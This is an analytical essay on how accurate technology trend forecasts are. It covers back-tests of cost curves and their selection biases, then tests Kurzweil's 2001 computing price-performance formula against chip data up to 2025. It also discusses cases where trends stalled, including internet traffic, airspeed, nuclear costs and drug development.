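There is much less evidence for long forecasts. Up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond could not detect a consistent bias. Beyond that, there were signs that progress had been slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had enough data. Kurzweil's 2001 essay forecast 28 years ahead, to 2029, and only six of the 53 series are long enough to test a forecast of that length: milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, DRAM (the main type of computer memory) and solar modules. Milk has 79 years of data and accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, including nearly four-fifths of those more than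 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight did not change their results qualitatively, but equal weighting does not make up for the lack of long series.

### The missing series

The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond removed include crude oil, petrol, American corn, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They wanted to study technologies that improve, so they tested each series for a significant downward trend and dropped those without one. But they applied the test to the full record, and a forecaster in 1980 could not have known which technologies would still show a significant improvement decades later.

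Suppose a technology's cost fell for ten years and then rose for fifteen. A forecaster in year ten would have extended the fall and been badly wrong. But the whole series might show no significant improvement, and the study would then exclude it, along with the failed forecast. Although each forecast used only earlier data, the study selected its series using later data as well. Its results therefore show how well trend forecasts work for technologies that turn out to keep improving, but a forecaster needs to know how often an improving technology stops.

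Excluding one series in five, a large share, could have raised or lowered the average cost error. Some of the missing series were probably easy to forecast, since a cost that hardly changes leaves little room for error. Refined sugar was among the best-forecast products in Nagy and colleagues' study. The greater danger is that the sample makes reversals look rarer than they are. As a check, Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis many times on random halves of the data and got similar results, but they drew every half from the 53 series that had passed the test. A fairer procedure would select technologies again for each starting year, using only the improvement visible by then.

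The original database was also selective. Its compilers took whatever data they could find, mostly from published studies of falling costs, and Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a representative sample of technologies. Of the 53 series, 39 are chemicals. Many of those come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of their raw materials. Only four series are computer or communications hardware, the field Kurzweil relies on most, and those four improved much faster than almost everything else in the sample.

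### From cost errors to date errors

These studies report errors in cost, while a dated forecast needs the error in years. The conversion is simple. Suppose that the logarithm of a cost should fall by 0.10 a year and is now 0.10 higher than forecast. The forecast line was at this level one year ago, so the technology is one year behind schedule. Dividing the typical error in log cost by the yearly drift therefore gives the typical date error:

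date error ≈ (K/|μ|) · √(A*/(1 + θ²)).

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. With θ at 0.63 and a horizon of ten years, A* is 32.9 and the square root of A*/(1 + θ²) is 4.85. Multiplying by 0.15/0.10 gives a standard deviation of 7.3 years. For DRAM, a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38 from 36 yearly changes give 4.1 years. Under the model, about one forecast in three would miss by more than one standard deviation.

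The table adds three other products. The figures for beer and aluminium use the estimates of Lafond and colleagues.

| Product | Drift (μ) | K | Forecast fall in cost over ten years | Typical cost error | Typical date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | Factor of 3.2 | 2.3 years |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | Factor of 6.2 | 4.1 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | Factor of 2.1 | 7.3 years |
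| Beer | −0.036 | 0.042 | 1.4-fold | Factor of 1.3 | 6.3 years |
| Aluminium | −0.015 | 0.044 | 1.2-fold | Factor of 1.3 | 16 years |

Forecasts of when a product will reach a given cost can be least reliable for the products whose costs are easiest to forecast. A ten-year forecast of the price of aluminium is typically within about 30 percent of the actual price, but the price falls so slowly that an error of this size puts the date off by 16 years. A forecast for DRAM can miss the price by a factor of six but the date by only four years. This supports Kurzweil's decision to concentrate on computing, where the trends are steep.

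Even a very steep trend leaves a sizeable error in the forecast date, because technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Across the 53 series, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility K was roughly 0.02 + 0.76|μ|, where |μ| is the rate of improvement. The ratio K/|μ| in the date formula is therefore at least 0.76 for a typical technology. With about 35 years of data, a ratio of 0.76 gives a date error of almost four years for a forecast ten years ahead. Transistors had a smaller error because their progress was unusually regular.

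The same calculation gives about 5 years for transistors and 8 for DRAM at a horizon of 28 years, the time from Kurzweil's 2001 essay to 2029. These figures apply only to when a price reaches a given level, not to when any capability arrives.

Delays can also be longer than the symmetrical figures suggest. If the trend line reaches a given solar price in ten years, the chance under the model that the actual price is below that level is 16 percent after about 5 years, 50 percent after 10 and 84 percent after almost 23. For DRAM, the corresponding times are about 7, 10 and 15 years. Uncertainty grows over time, so the range extends further on the late side than on the early side.

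### The 2013 solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used their model to forecast solar module prices from 2013 to 2030. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year and gave a 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

In 2013 dollars, the central forecast is about 25 cents a watt in 2025 and 15 cents in 2030. For 2025, the range is 11 to 56 cents within one standard deviation and 5 cents to $1.27 within two. A price of 11 cents in 2025 would therefore be within one standard deviation of the forecast, even though it would come eight years before the trend line reaches that level in 2033.

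A small revision to the drift also moves the dates noticeably. Lafond and colleagues estimated a drift of −0.121 from a 41-year solar series, seven years longer than the one used for the original forecast. Starting from the 2013 price, modules reach 20 cents a watt in early 2027 with a drift of −0.10 and in late 2024 with a drift of −0.121.

Nagy and colleagues used data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They describe these ranges as expected errors, which are narrower than confidence limits. Coal power cost roughly 5 cents at the plant at the time, and the central forecast for solar falls below that level around 2022. At the low end of the range, solar would already cost less than that by 2020, while at the high end it would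 still cost more than twice as much in 2030. The forecast indicated the direction and approximate speed of the change in solar costs, but its range for the crossing year spanned more than a decade.

### Trend models and expert judgement

The usual alternative to a trend model is to ask experts. In 2021 Meng, Way, Verdolini and Díaz Anadón compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against later costs. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, all the methods, including expert forecasts, tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, so asking experts would not have removed the bias.

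This is the opposite of the bias that Farmer and Lafond found at long horizons, where progress was slightly slower than forecast. Six energy technologies are a small sample, and the long-horizon results depend on a few series, so neither finding justifies adding or subtracting years from trend forecasts in general. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite American forecasts of nuclear power costs, which were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They recommend using both experts and trend models, because experts know things that a cost series does not contain, and a back-test can measure how reliable a model has been.

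The 2024 review also describes a test on computing by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. The method succeeded, with all the actual counts inside the forecast intervals, but four years is only two doublings at the traditional rate. In another study, which used data from *Jane's All the World's Aircraft* and Wikipedia, a Lotka–Volterra model, a type biologists developed for interacting species, gave the best forecasts, ahead of both Moore's law and logistic S-curves.

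*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of research on these cost curves at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Much of the evidence comes from this group. Farmer co-wrote all three large back-tests of costs, and all three rely mainly on the Santa Fe database. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams using separate data would be.

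### Forecasts of how far a technology spreads

Cost forecasts don't predict how widely a technology will be used. Farmer and Lafond made a rough forecast of solar energy's use by extending its exponential growth, which put solar at 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario for 2050, solar panels supplied only 16 percent of electricity, which is itself just part of energy consumption. Farmer and Lafond warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and they gave no error range for the 2027 date.

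The use of a technology must eventually level off, so later work by the Oxford group uses S-curves. The ceiling is the hard part to estimate. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, shows that standard fitting methods tend to put it too low, sometimes even when 30 percent of the curve is visible. To correct for this, he generates artificial S-curves with known ceilings, fits them in the standard way, measures how far the estimates fall short, and adjusts the estimate for the real technology accordingly. When he applied this to electric cars and solar panels, the corrected curves pointed to continued growth.

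This finding weakens one argument against Kurzweil. Critics such as Modis fit S-curves to unfinished trends and conclude that growth will end soon. If the standard methods underestimate ceilings, some of those conclusions will be too pessimistic. But Wagenvoort studied the spread of technologies, and the same bias may not affect curves for chip performance.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, back-tested S-curve forecasts on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Unlike the logistic curve, their preferred Bertalanffy–Richards curve can be asymmetrical, so growth need not slow down in the same way as it sped up. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two even when they started from 5 percent of the eventual level and looked decades ahead, which is impressive for S-curve forecasts made so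 early.

The effect of a factor-of-two error on a forecast date depends on the stage of growth. While use doubles every three years, the error shifts the date by three years. Near the top of the curve, the forecast may never come true. For example, a technology that levels off at half the expected ceiling will never reach 60 percent of that ceiling.

The forecast for solar power in 2050 is also very uncertain. Wagenvoort and colleagues expect about 85 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), which is similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. Their 90 percent interval runs from 18 to 290. Wagenvoort's thesis from earlier in 2026 had a similar central figure but an interval of 13 to 470. The method has changed in other ways too. A seminar abstract by Farmer describes a version of the study with 47 technologies and the Gompertz curve, another type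 of S-curve. Researchers normally refine a method as they collect data, but back-tests can overstate the accuracy of a method that was adjusted to the same historical record.

The back-tests also have a selection problem like the one in the cost studies. Wagenvoort's data preparation requires a complete S-curve, which excludes technologies that failed early, so the back-tests cannot show how often a technology fails after a promising start. He also removed outliers by hand, though he tested whether such subjective choices affected the results. The back-tests begin only once people have something to adopt, so they cannot help predict when a new capability will first exist.

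The delay before adoption appears to be getting shorter. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that this delay fell from 50 years (before 1950) to 15 years (after 2000). This supports Kurzweil's view that newer technologies spread faster, although 15 years is about twice the typical ten-year date error for solar modules. The study also found that developing economies use new technologies only 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do, so when a technology comes into common use depends heavily on the country.

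## What happened to the computing and communications curves

Very few of the cost series in the back-tests are long enough to test a forecast made decades ahead. Kurzweil published a formula for computing in 2001, and some of its dates have since passed, so it can be used as another long test.

By the formula, $1,000 should have bought about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. That is a little over half of the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil assigns to one human brain.

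### The forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's 2024 book charts the best price-performance of each period from 1939 to 2023, in constant 2023 dollars. In *AI escape velocity*, an interview with Bessemer Venture Partners, he gives the latest point as 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, for a Google computer; he told Science Friday 135 billion. At 130 billion, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The formula predicted about 83 times as much, or 1.9 orders of magnitude more. This agrees with *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a Letters from Prometheus essay that cites the data in the book's appendix and puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude.

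Inflation accounts for a small part of the gap. US consumer prices rose by about 75% between 2000 and 2023. If the formula's $1,000 is in year-2000 dollars, the shortfall is closer to 47-fold.

Kurzweil also writes that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, when his previous book on the Singularity appeared. The formula had predicted growth of about 220,000 times over that period. This accounts for a factor of 20 in the gap between prediction and outcome, and the remaining factor of four already existed in 2005. Price-performance did grow exponentially, doubling every sixteen months, but it did not accelerate as the formula predicted, with the doubling time shrinking from almost 14 months to 11.

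A gap of this size is easy to overlook on a chart like Kurzweil's. The formula rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up less than a tenth of the height. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that defends the curve, adds a new AMD graphics card to the old plot and concludes that the trend has continued "essentially unabated". The card provides 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second for $1,000, which is 1/135 of the formula's value.

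### Six years late, or seventeen

The formula's forecast passed 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2017, so in 2023 the hardware was six years behind schedule. Kurzweil makes the same conversion in his essay, where he equates a factor of 100 with about six years. The hardware would reach the 2023 forecast in six more years only if price-performance began to more than double every year, as in the formula. At the rates people have measured, it would take much longer.

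Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman 2024), also from Epoch AI, gave a lower estimate. The table starts from Kurzweil's figure for 2023 and applies each rate in turn.

| Rate of improvement | Doubling time | Wait after 2023 | Year the 2023 forecast comes true |
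|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 11 months | 6 years | 2029 |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 16 months | 8.5 years | 2031 |
| Epoch AI, 49 percent a year | 1.7 years | 11 years | 2034 |
| Rahman, 30 percent a year | 2.6 years | 17 years | 2040 |

The slower growth also weakens Kurzweil's argument that a wrong estimate of the brain's capacity hardly matters. An estimate that is ten times too low delays the date by three years under the formula, but by almost nine years if growth is 30 percent a year.

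In 2001, Kurzweil gave two dates for this milestone, 2020 and 2023. Only 2023 fits the formula, which gives 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 2020, about a seventeenth of the brain figure. A test of the method should therefore use 2023, although his own chart does not reach the brain figure by either date.

His forecasts for supercomputers came closer. He expected IBM's Blue Gene to reach 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005 and supercomputers to match a brain by 2010. Another IBM computer was the first to sustain 10¹⁵, in 2008, and a later Blue Gene reached a peak of 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2012. Governments can buy a bigger supercomputer when chips improve too slowly, which a fixed budget of $1,000 doesn't allow.

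### What counts as a calculation

Chips can calculate with shorter numbers, which are less precise but need smaller circuits and less movement of data. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, and an 8-bit number about two. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. According to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv5e*, Google's TPU v5e, a chip designed for neural networks, performs 197 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 393 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The TPU v5e is the last machine in Kurzweil's data, so his final point can differ by a factor of two depending on which number length is used.

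The range is wider for the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card that cost $1,600. It performs about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second. A commenter on the forum post gives its 8-bit speed as 661 trillion, or 1,321 trillion with "sparsity", a mode that skips half of the numbers in a calculation. The table compares these peak speeds with the formula's value for 2023.

| Chip and type of calculation | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Times below the formula |
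|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e, 16-bit | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 260 |
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210 |
| AMD RX 7600, 32-bit | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 135 |
| TPU v5e, 8-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 130 |
| Last point on Kurzweil's chart | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83 |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26 |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit with sparsity | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13 |

The most favourable count therefore removes a good part of the shortfall, but not all of it. It also ranks a graphics card for video games above the Google chip that Kurzweil treats as the best of its year. All of these speeds are higher than a user would get in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

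Prices are uncertain too. Google did not sell the TPU v5e, so the table uses the forum post's estimate of $4,730, derived partly from hourly rental rates. Kurzweil's figure implies about $3,000 if he counted 8-bit operations. Converting rent into a purchase price requires assuming how long the chip will be useful. A chip rented at $1 an hour brings in about $8,800 in one year and $26,000 in three, so the implied price-performance can differ threefold. Rent also covers electricity, cooling and the owner's profit. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out running costs and counts only 32-bit operations.

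Some of the forum's commenters argued about whether to use prices. One wrote that Nvidia's profit margins were so high that its chips would offer about ten times as much computing per dollar if they sold at manufacturing cost. Another replied that manufacturing cost excludes spending on research and development, which pays for the next generation of chips. The reply is persuasive, and Kurzweil's forecast was in any case about what $1,000 would buy.

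Another possible measure is the number of general-purpose instructions per second that a dollar buys. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that this number rises tenfold every 5.6 years. If $1,000 had bought the computing power the formula gives for 2000, and that amount had then grown at this rate, it would have been less than 1/300 of the formula's figure for 2023. Kurzweil's chart starts with machines that could run any program and ends with chips that mostly multiply matrices. polymath07 (2024), a reader's blog, notes that the early points are estimates from instruction ratings and that the last two are Google TPUs.

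### The hundredfold allowance

One passage in the 2001 essay could close the gap. Kurzweil writes that his figures for 2000 onwards assume neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, particularly on partly analog circuits. On this reading, the 10¹⁶ calculations he forecast for 2023 would cost as much as 10¹⁴ ordinary ones, and the AMD card, at 8 × 10¹³, would be almost exactly on schedule.

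On that reading, the discount was the part that failed. Companies did design chips for neural networks, as Kurzweil expected, but the TPU v5e provides about as many 8-bit calculations per dollar as the AMD card provides 32-bit ones. On the RTX 4090, switching from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic multiplies throughput by eight, or by 16 with sparsity. Nobody brought to market analog circuits that were a hundred times cheaper. Applying the discount to Kurzweil's own 2023 figure would also count it twice, because that figure already describes a neural-network chip.

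It is unclear how much of the allowance the formula includes. Kurzweil fitted it to the computers of the twentieth century, and it has no hundredfold jump at 2000. But he also writes that the computing speed $1,000 could buy was rising by a million instructions per second every day. If price-performance was doubling yearly, that implies a level of about 500 million instructions per second, whereas the formula gives 4.5 billion for 2001. The curve may already have been too high for ordinary computers when he published it.

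More recently, in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he also points to software, saying that the true gain is the improvement in hardware multiplied by the improvement in software, which can be a factor of millions. However, the 2001 formula counts calculations, and better software makes a computer more useful without making its chip perform more of them.

### Clock speeds and the end of Dennard scaling

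Kurzweil described Moore's law in 2001 as a double gain. Every two years engineers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip, and because electrons had less distance to travel, the circuits also ran twice as fast. The second gain depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. The power a switching transistor uses is roughly

P = C · V² · f,

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency, the number of steps per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor k. Capacitance falls by k and the square of the voltage by k², while the clock can run k times faster. Power per transistor therefore falls by k². So does the area of each transistor, and the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre than before. With k at 1.4, each generation has twice as many transistors and a clock that is 40 percent faster.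 (Designers achieved the rest of the speed-up by breaking instructions into shorter steps.)

New Space Economy's *The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (2026) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2005. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leakage grows quickly as designers lower the voltage at which they switch. Once the voltage stopped falling, a smaller, faster transistor used as much power as the old one in half the area. Each generation would have produced twice as much heat per square millimetre, more than any affordable cooling could remove.

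Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz. If speeds had kept doubling every two years, they would have reached almost 3,900 gigahertz.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more things at once, first by putting several processors on a chip and later by building chips for particular kinds of work. According to 2026 slides by the computer scientist John Hennessy, the core of an Intel Skylake processor uses 21 percent of its area for arithmetic and 30 percent for controlling the flow of instructions. Google's second TPU uses 39 percent for arithmetic and 2 percent for control. A neural network repeats the same simple operations billions of times, so its chip needs little control circuitry. Many TPUs can also share a task. According to Norm Jouppi, who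 leads their design at Google, the links between them were 50 times faster than Ethernet, the standard network technology, at a tenth of the cost.

Some of the gains that kept price-performance growing cannot be repeated many times. Designers can devote more of a chip to arithmetic only until it fills the chip. They have already halved the length of numbers three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can halve it only twice more, to a single bit. A forecaster who extends the recent trend assumes that engineers will find other savings of similar size.

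### The successor that Kurzweil expected

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips by 2019. His leading example was circuits made from carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. Such circuits were already working in laboratories in 2001, and he calculated that one cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

Nanotube circuits are still far from that. In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, when commercial silicon chips had billions. Silicon lasted longer than Kurzweil predicted. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced denser generations of transistors in 2020, 2022 and 2025, although each brought smaller savings than earlier generations did.

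He was partly right about the third dimension. Manufacturers stack memory chips, and the TPU v5e has such stacks beside its processor. Processors are harder to stack because heat cannot easily escape from the inner layers. A commenter on the forum post expects most transistors in a stacked processor to stay switched off for that reason. Hennessy's slides list 3D integration among possible developments after 2025, with a question mark.

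The old method slowed in about 2005, when clock speeds stalled. Specialised silicon chips made up for much of the slowdown and kept price-performance growing exponentially, though more slowly than in the late 1990s. Whether they count as his sixth method depends on how that method is defined.

### Chip prices since 2023

Epoch AI calculated its estimate of 49 percent a year by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. It measured performance as each chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself count as an improvement. In 8-bit terms, $1,000 bought about 7 × 10¹³ calculations per second in early 2023 and 1.75 × 10¹⁴ at the end of 2025. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025. The average buyer's computing power per dollar was therefore about 150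 times below the curve in early 2023 and almost 300 times below it at the end of 2025.

Three years is a short period for fitting a trend, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI therefore gives a range of 36 to 66 percent a year. A longer comparison supports the central figure. Nvidia's GB300 offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100, launched in 2016, a gain that also averages 49 percent a year over nine years.

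Some of the remaining differences are due to what the price includes. The chip with the best price-performance in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025 was Google's TPU v6e, at about two and a half times that of Nvidia's GB300. But Google pays only what it costs to have the chip made, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. Another Epoch AI series divides the price of a complete server by its eight chips, so its price per chip includes the equipment that connects them.

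These recent rates are close to the historical average. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *The Progress of Computing* that computer power for a given cost grew by nearly 50 percent a year between 1940 and 2002. Growth in Kurzweil's chart averages 56 percent a year from 1939 to 2023. An exponential with a doubling time of 18 to 21 months fits all these rates reasonably well.

The pace sped up for a while. A former chip designer commented on the forum post that, on Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing, price-performance rose a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003. The next hundredfold gain took nine years and the one after that took eleven. Letters from Prometheus also cites a study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López of the world's total computing capacity, which grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that,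 although these figures include the growing number of machines. Kurzweil fitted his formula in 2001, during the fastest period, and wrongly assumed that the acceleration was permanent.

His latest figures are higher. In a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, and again in the TWiT interview, he says a new Nvidia chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. Epoch's data imply about 180 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar for the GB300, so he may have counted operations on shorter numbers or used a lower price. Half a trillion is a hundredth of what the 2001 formula gives for 2025, but it is half the trillion he now gives as the threshold for 2029. At his own rate of growth, the hardware would cross this lower threshold about two years early. He told his interviewers that he saw no reason to adjust the date.

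### The rise in memory prices

A computer also needs memory, which Kurzweil's measure leaves out. Memory prices rose steeply in late 2025 and kept rising in early 2026. Samsung raised the price it charged business customers for a 32-gigabyte module from $149 in September to $239 in November, an increase of 60 percent. Manufacturers had moved production to the stacked memory that AI chips use, which left less ordinary memory for phones and personal computers.

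The first of those increases cancelled about a year of progress on the long-run DRAM trend. In the back-tests, forecast dates for DRAM were typically off by about four years, so one such shortage is within the normal range of error. The shortage is more of a problem for AI forecasts, because the demand that pays for better AI chips also raised the price of a part they depend on. Epoch's series does not capture this because it gives most chips a single price throughout and ends in 2025.

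### Internet traffic and the fibre boom

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth in communications had been "even more explosive than in computation". Many people in the telecommunications industry thought so too. In the late 1990s, executives at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the 100-day figure in a 1998 report.

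Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs used figures from network operators to check the industry's claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. They found that it was roughly doubling every year. Traffic had grown about as fast as the industry claimed for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when the public first went online in large numbers, then returned to its earlier rate. Over four years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 25,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16.

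Telephone and network companies laid enough fibre-optic cable for the higher figure. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its owners had planned. By most estimates, operators were using only a few percent of the installed fibre when the boom ended. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom both filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

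The investors were right that traffic would grow exponentially for years, but they lost their money because they had the wrong doubling time. Kurzweil's numbers were better than the industry's, since the host counts in his essay double every year, the same rate Coffman and Odlyzko found for traffic.

His view that communications improve faster than exponentially in the long run also has some support. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, which includes bandwidth and its cost among its measures, finds that pattern over long periods but questions whether such trends can continue.

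### Wireless capacity

Kurzweil said that wireless "power" was doubling every 10 to 11 months but gave no unit for it, so the result depends on how one interprets the term. Even if it doubled only every 11 months, wireless power would have grown about 76-million-fold between 2001 and 2025.

Connection speeds grew at well below Kurzweil's rate. Mobile phones received data at roughly 40 kilobits per second in 2001, and a good 5G connection provided a few hundred megabits per second in 2025. Speeds therefore rose about ten-thousandfold, or one doubling every 22 months. At Kurzweil's rate, a phone would have received about 3 terabits per second in 2025.

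Another measure is how many conversations the radio spectrum can carry at once in a given area. Martin Cooper, who led the development of the first handheld mobile phone, estimated that this number had doubled about every 30 months since the first radio transmissions in the 1890s. At that rate, the number would have grown about 800-fold between 2001 and 2025.

The claim fits the record best if "power" means the total data that mobile networks carry. Cisco estimated that this traffic grew 2.6-fold in 2010, doubling in less than nine months, which is faster than Kurzweil claimed. But people were then buying their first smartphones, and growth slowed once most had one. Ericsson put growth at 19 percent for the year to early 2025, a doubling time of four years.

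## Other technologies whose trends stopped, reversed or changed speed

Computing fell behind Kurzweil's 2001 curve, but its price-performance kept growing exponentially. Several other technologies improved steadily for decades and then stopped improving on the measure forecasters were tracking. For some the trend reversed, and for others it sped up so suddenly that earlier forecasts were far too cautious.

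### Aircraft speed

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. In 1947 the American test pilot Chuck Yeager passed the speed of sound, at about 700 miles an hour. Aircraft also grew in size and range. According to NASA, the JN-4, an early American biplane, weighed 2,145 pounds and had a useful range of less than 200 miles, while the Boeing 747B weighed 775,000 pounds and could fly about 6,000 miles.

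In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the top speed of travel from walking and horses through ships, trains and aircraft to rockets. Each kind of vehicle got faster and then levelled off, but a new kind always took over, so the combined curve grew steeper even on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil later made the same argument about computing. Stine concluded that people would travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982, and thought it might happen sooner. He had no idea how they would do it, but inferred from the curve that somebody must be about to make a breakthrough.

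According to Stine, officers at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew this curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. He told the story after the launch, so it is poor evidence that the curve predicted satellites. He published his own prediction, for 1982, two decades in advance, and it failed completely. The crew of Apollo 10 reached almost 25,000 miles an hour in 1969, and fifty years later nobody had travelled faster.

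The airspeed record stopped rising with little warning. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical technology trends, finds that the record rose by 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of that trend. After that, the record rose by 129 miles an hour each year. An American spy plane, the SR-71, reached 2,193 miles an hour in 1976, a record that still stands. If the record had kept rising at the faster rate for another fifty years, it would have reached about 8,600 miles an hour.

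Engineers expected passengers to benefit too. In May 1962 the Boeing paper *Trends in Commercial Air Transport* (Goodmanson and Romberg, 1962) predicted that supersonic airliners would probably carry most long-haul traffic. In the early 1970s the industry magazine Aerospace was discussing hydrogen-fuelled airliners three times as fast as Concorde. But Concorde entered service in 1976 with a fleet of only 14, and its airlines retired it in 2003. In *the future is not what it used to be*, the economist Kay (1998) observed that people crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and by six-hour jet flight in 1969, and that the service was essentially the same thirty years later.

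The main reason was cost. Air resistance rises sharply near the speed of sound. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about seven pounds of lift for each pound of drag, against about seventeen for a 747, so it burned far more fuel per passenger. It also made a sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. In a 1997 online argument titled *thechnology*, one participant said that air transport had improved exponentially from 1903 to 1970 and then stopped, and that nobody in 1970 knew it was over. Another blamed the ban and the oil embargo. The order of events partly supports the first view, because Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect and well before the embargo. Either way, the speed curve contained no information about fuel prices or how much noise voters would tolerate.

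Aviation kept improving on other measures, and a forecaster who had tracked fuel use instead of speed would have seen no plateau. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that new airliners in 2014 burned about 45 percent less fuel for the same work than new airliners in 1968.

### Nuclear power and new drugs

Nuclear power and solar cells came into use at almost the same time, with the first commercial reactor in 1956 and the first solar-powered satellite in 1958. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of solar modules then fell by a factor of about 2,330, while American nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive.

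Official forecasts did not keep up with the rising costs. In 2008 the US Congressional Budget Office found that 75 American reactors on which construction began between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. The estimates got worse as the industry gained experience. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their estimates, and those begun in the mid-1970s cost almost four times theirs. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about a thousand reactors by 2000, but it had 104.

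American nuclear construction costs rose for several reasons. Regulators tightened safety rules while plants were going up, so builders had to redo finished work, and each delay added interest at the high rates of the 1970s. Utilities also ordered many different designs, which left builders little chance to learn by repetition. Under Wright's law, costs should have fallen as cumulative production grew, but in the United States they rose. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus reported in 2016 that South Korea, which repeatedly built a few standard designs, reduced its construction costs. The American trend therefore resulted partly from institutions, which a cost curve cannot predict.

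Drug development is a harder case for Kurzweil, because the tools did get exponentially better. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. They found that approvals per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They called the pattern "Eroom's law", after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same decades DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster, and a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many candidate molecules in a year.

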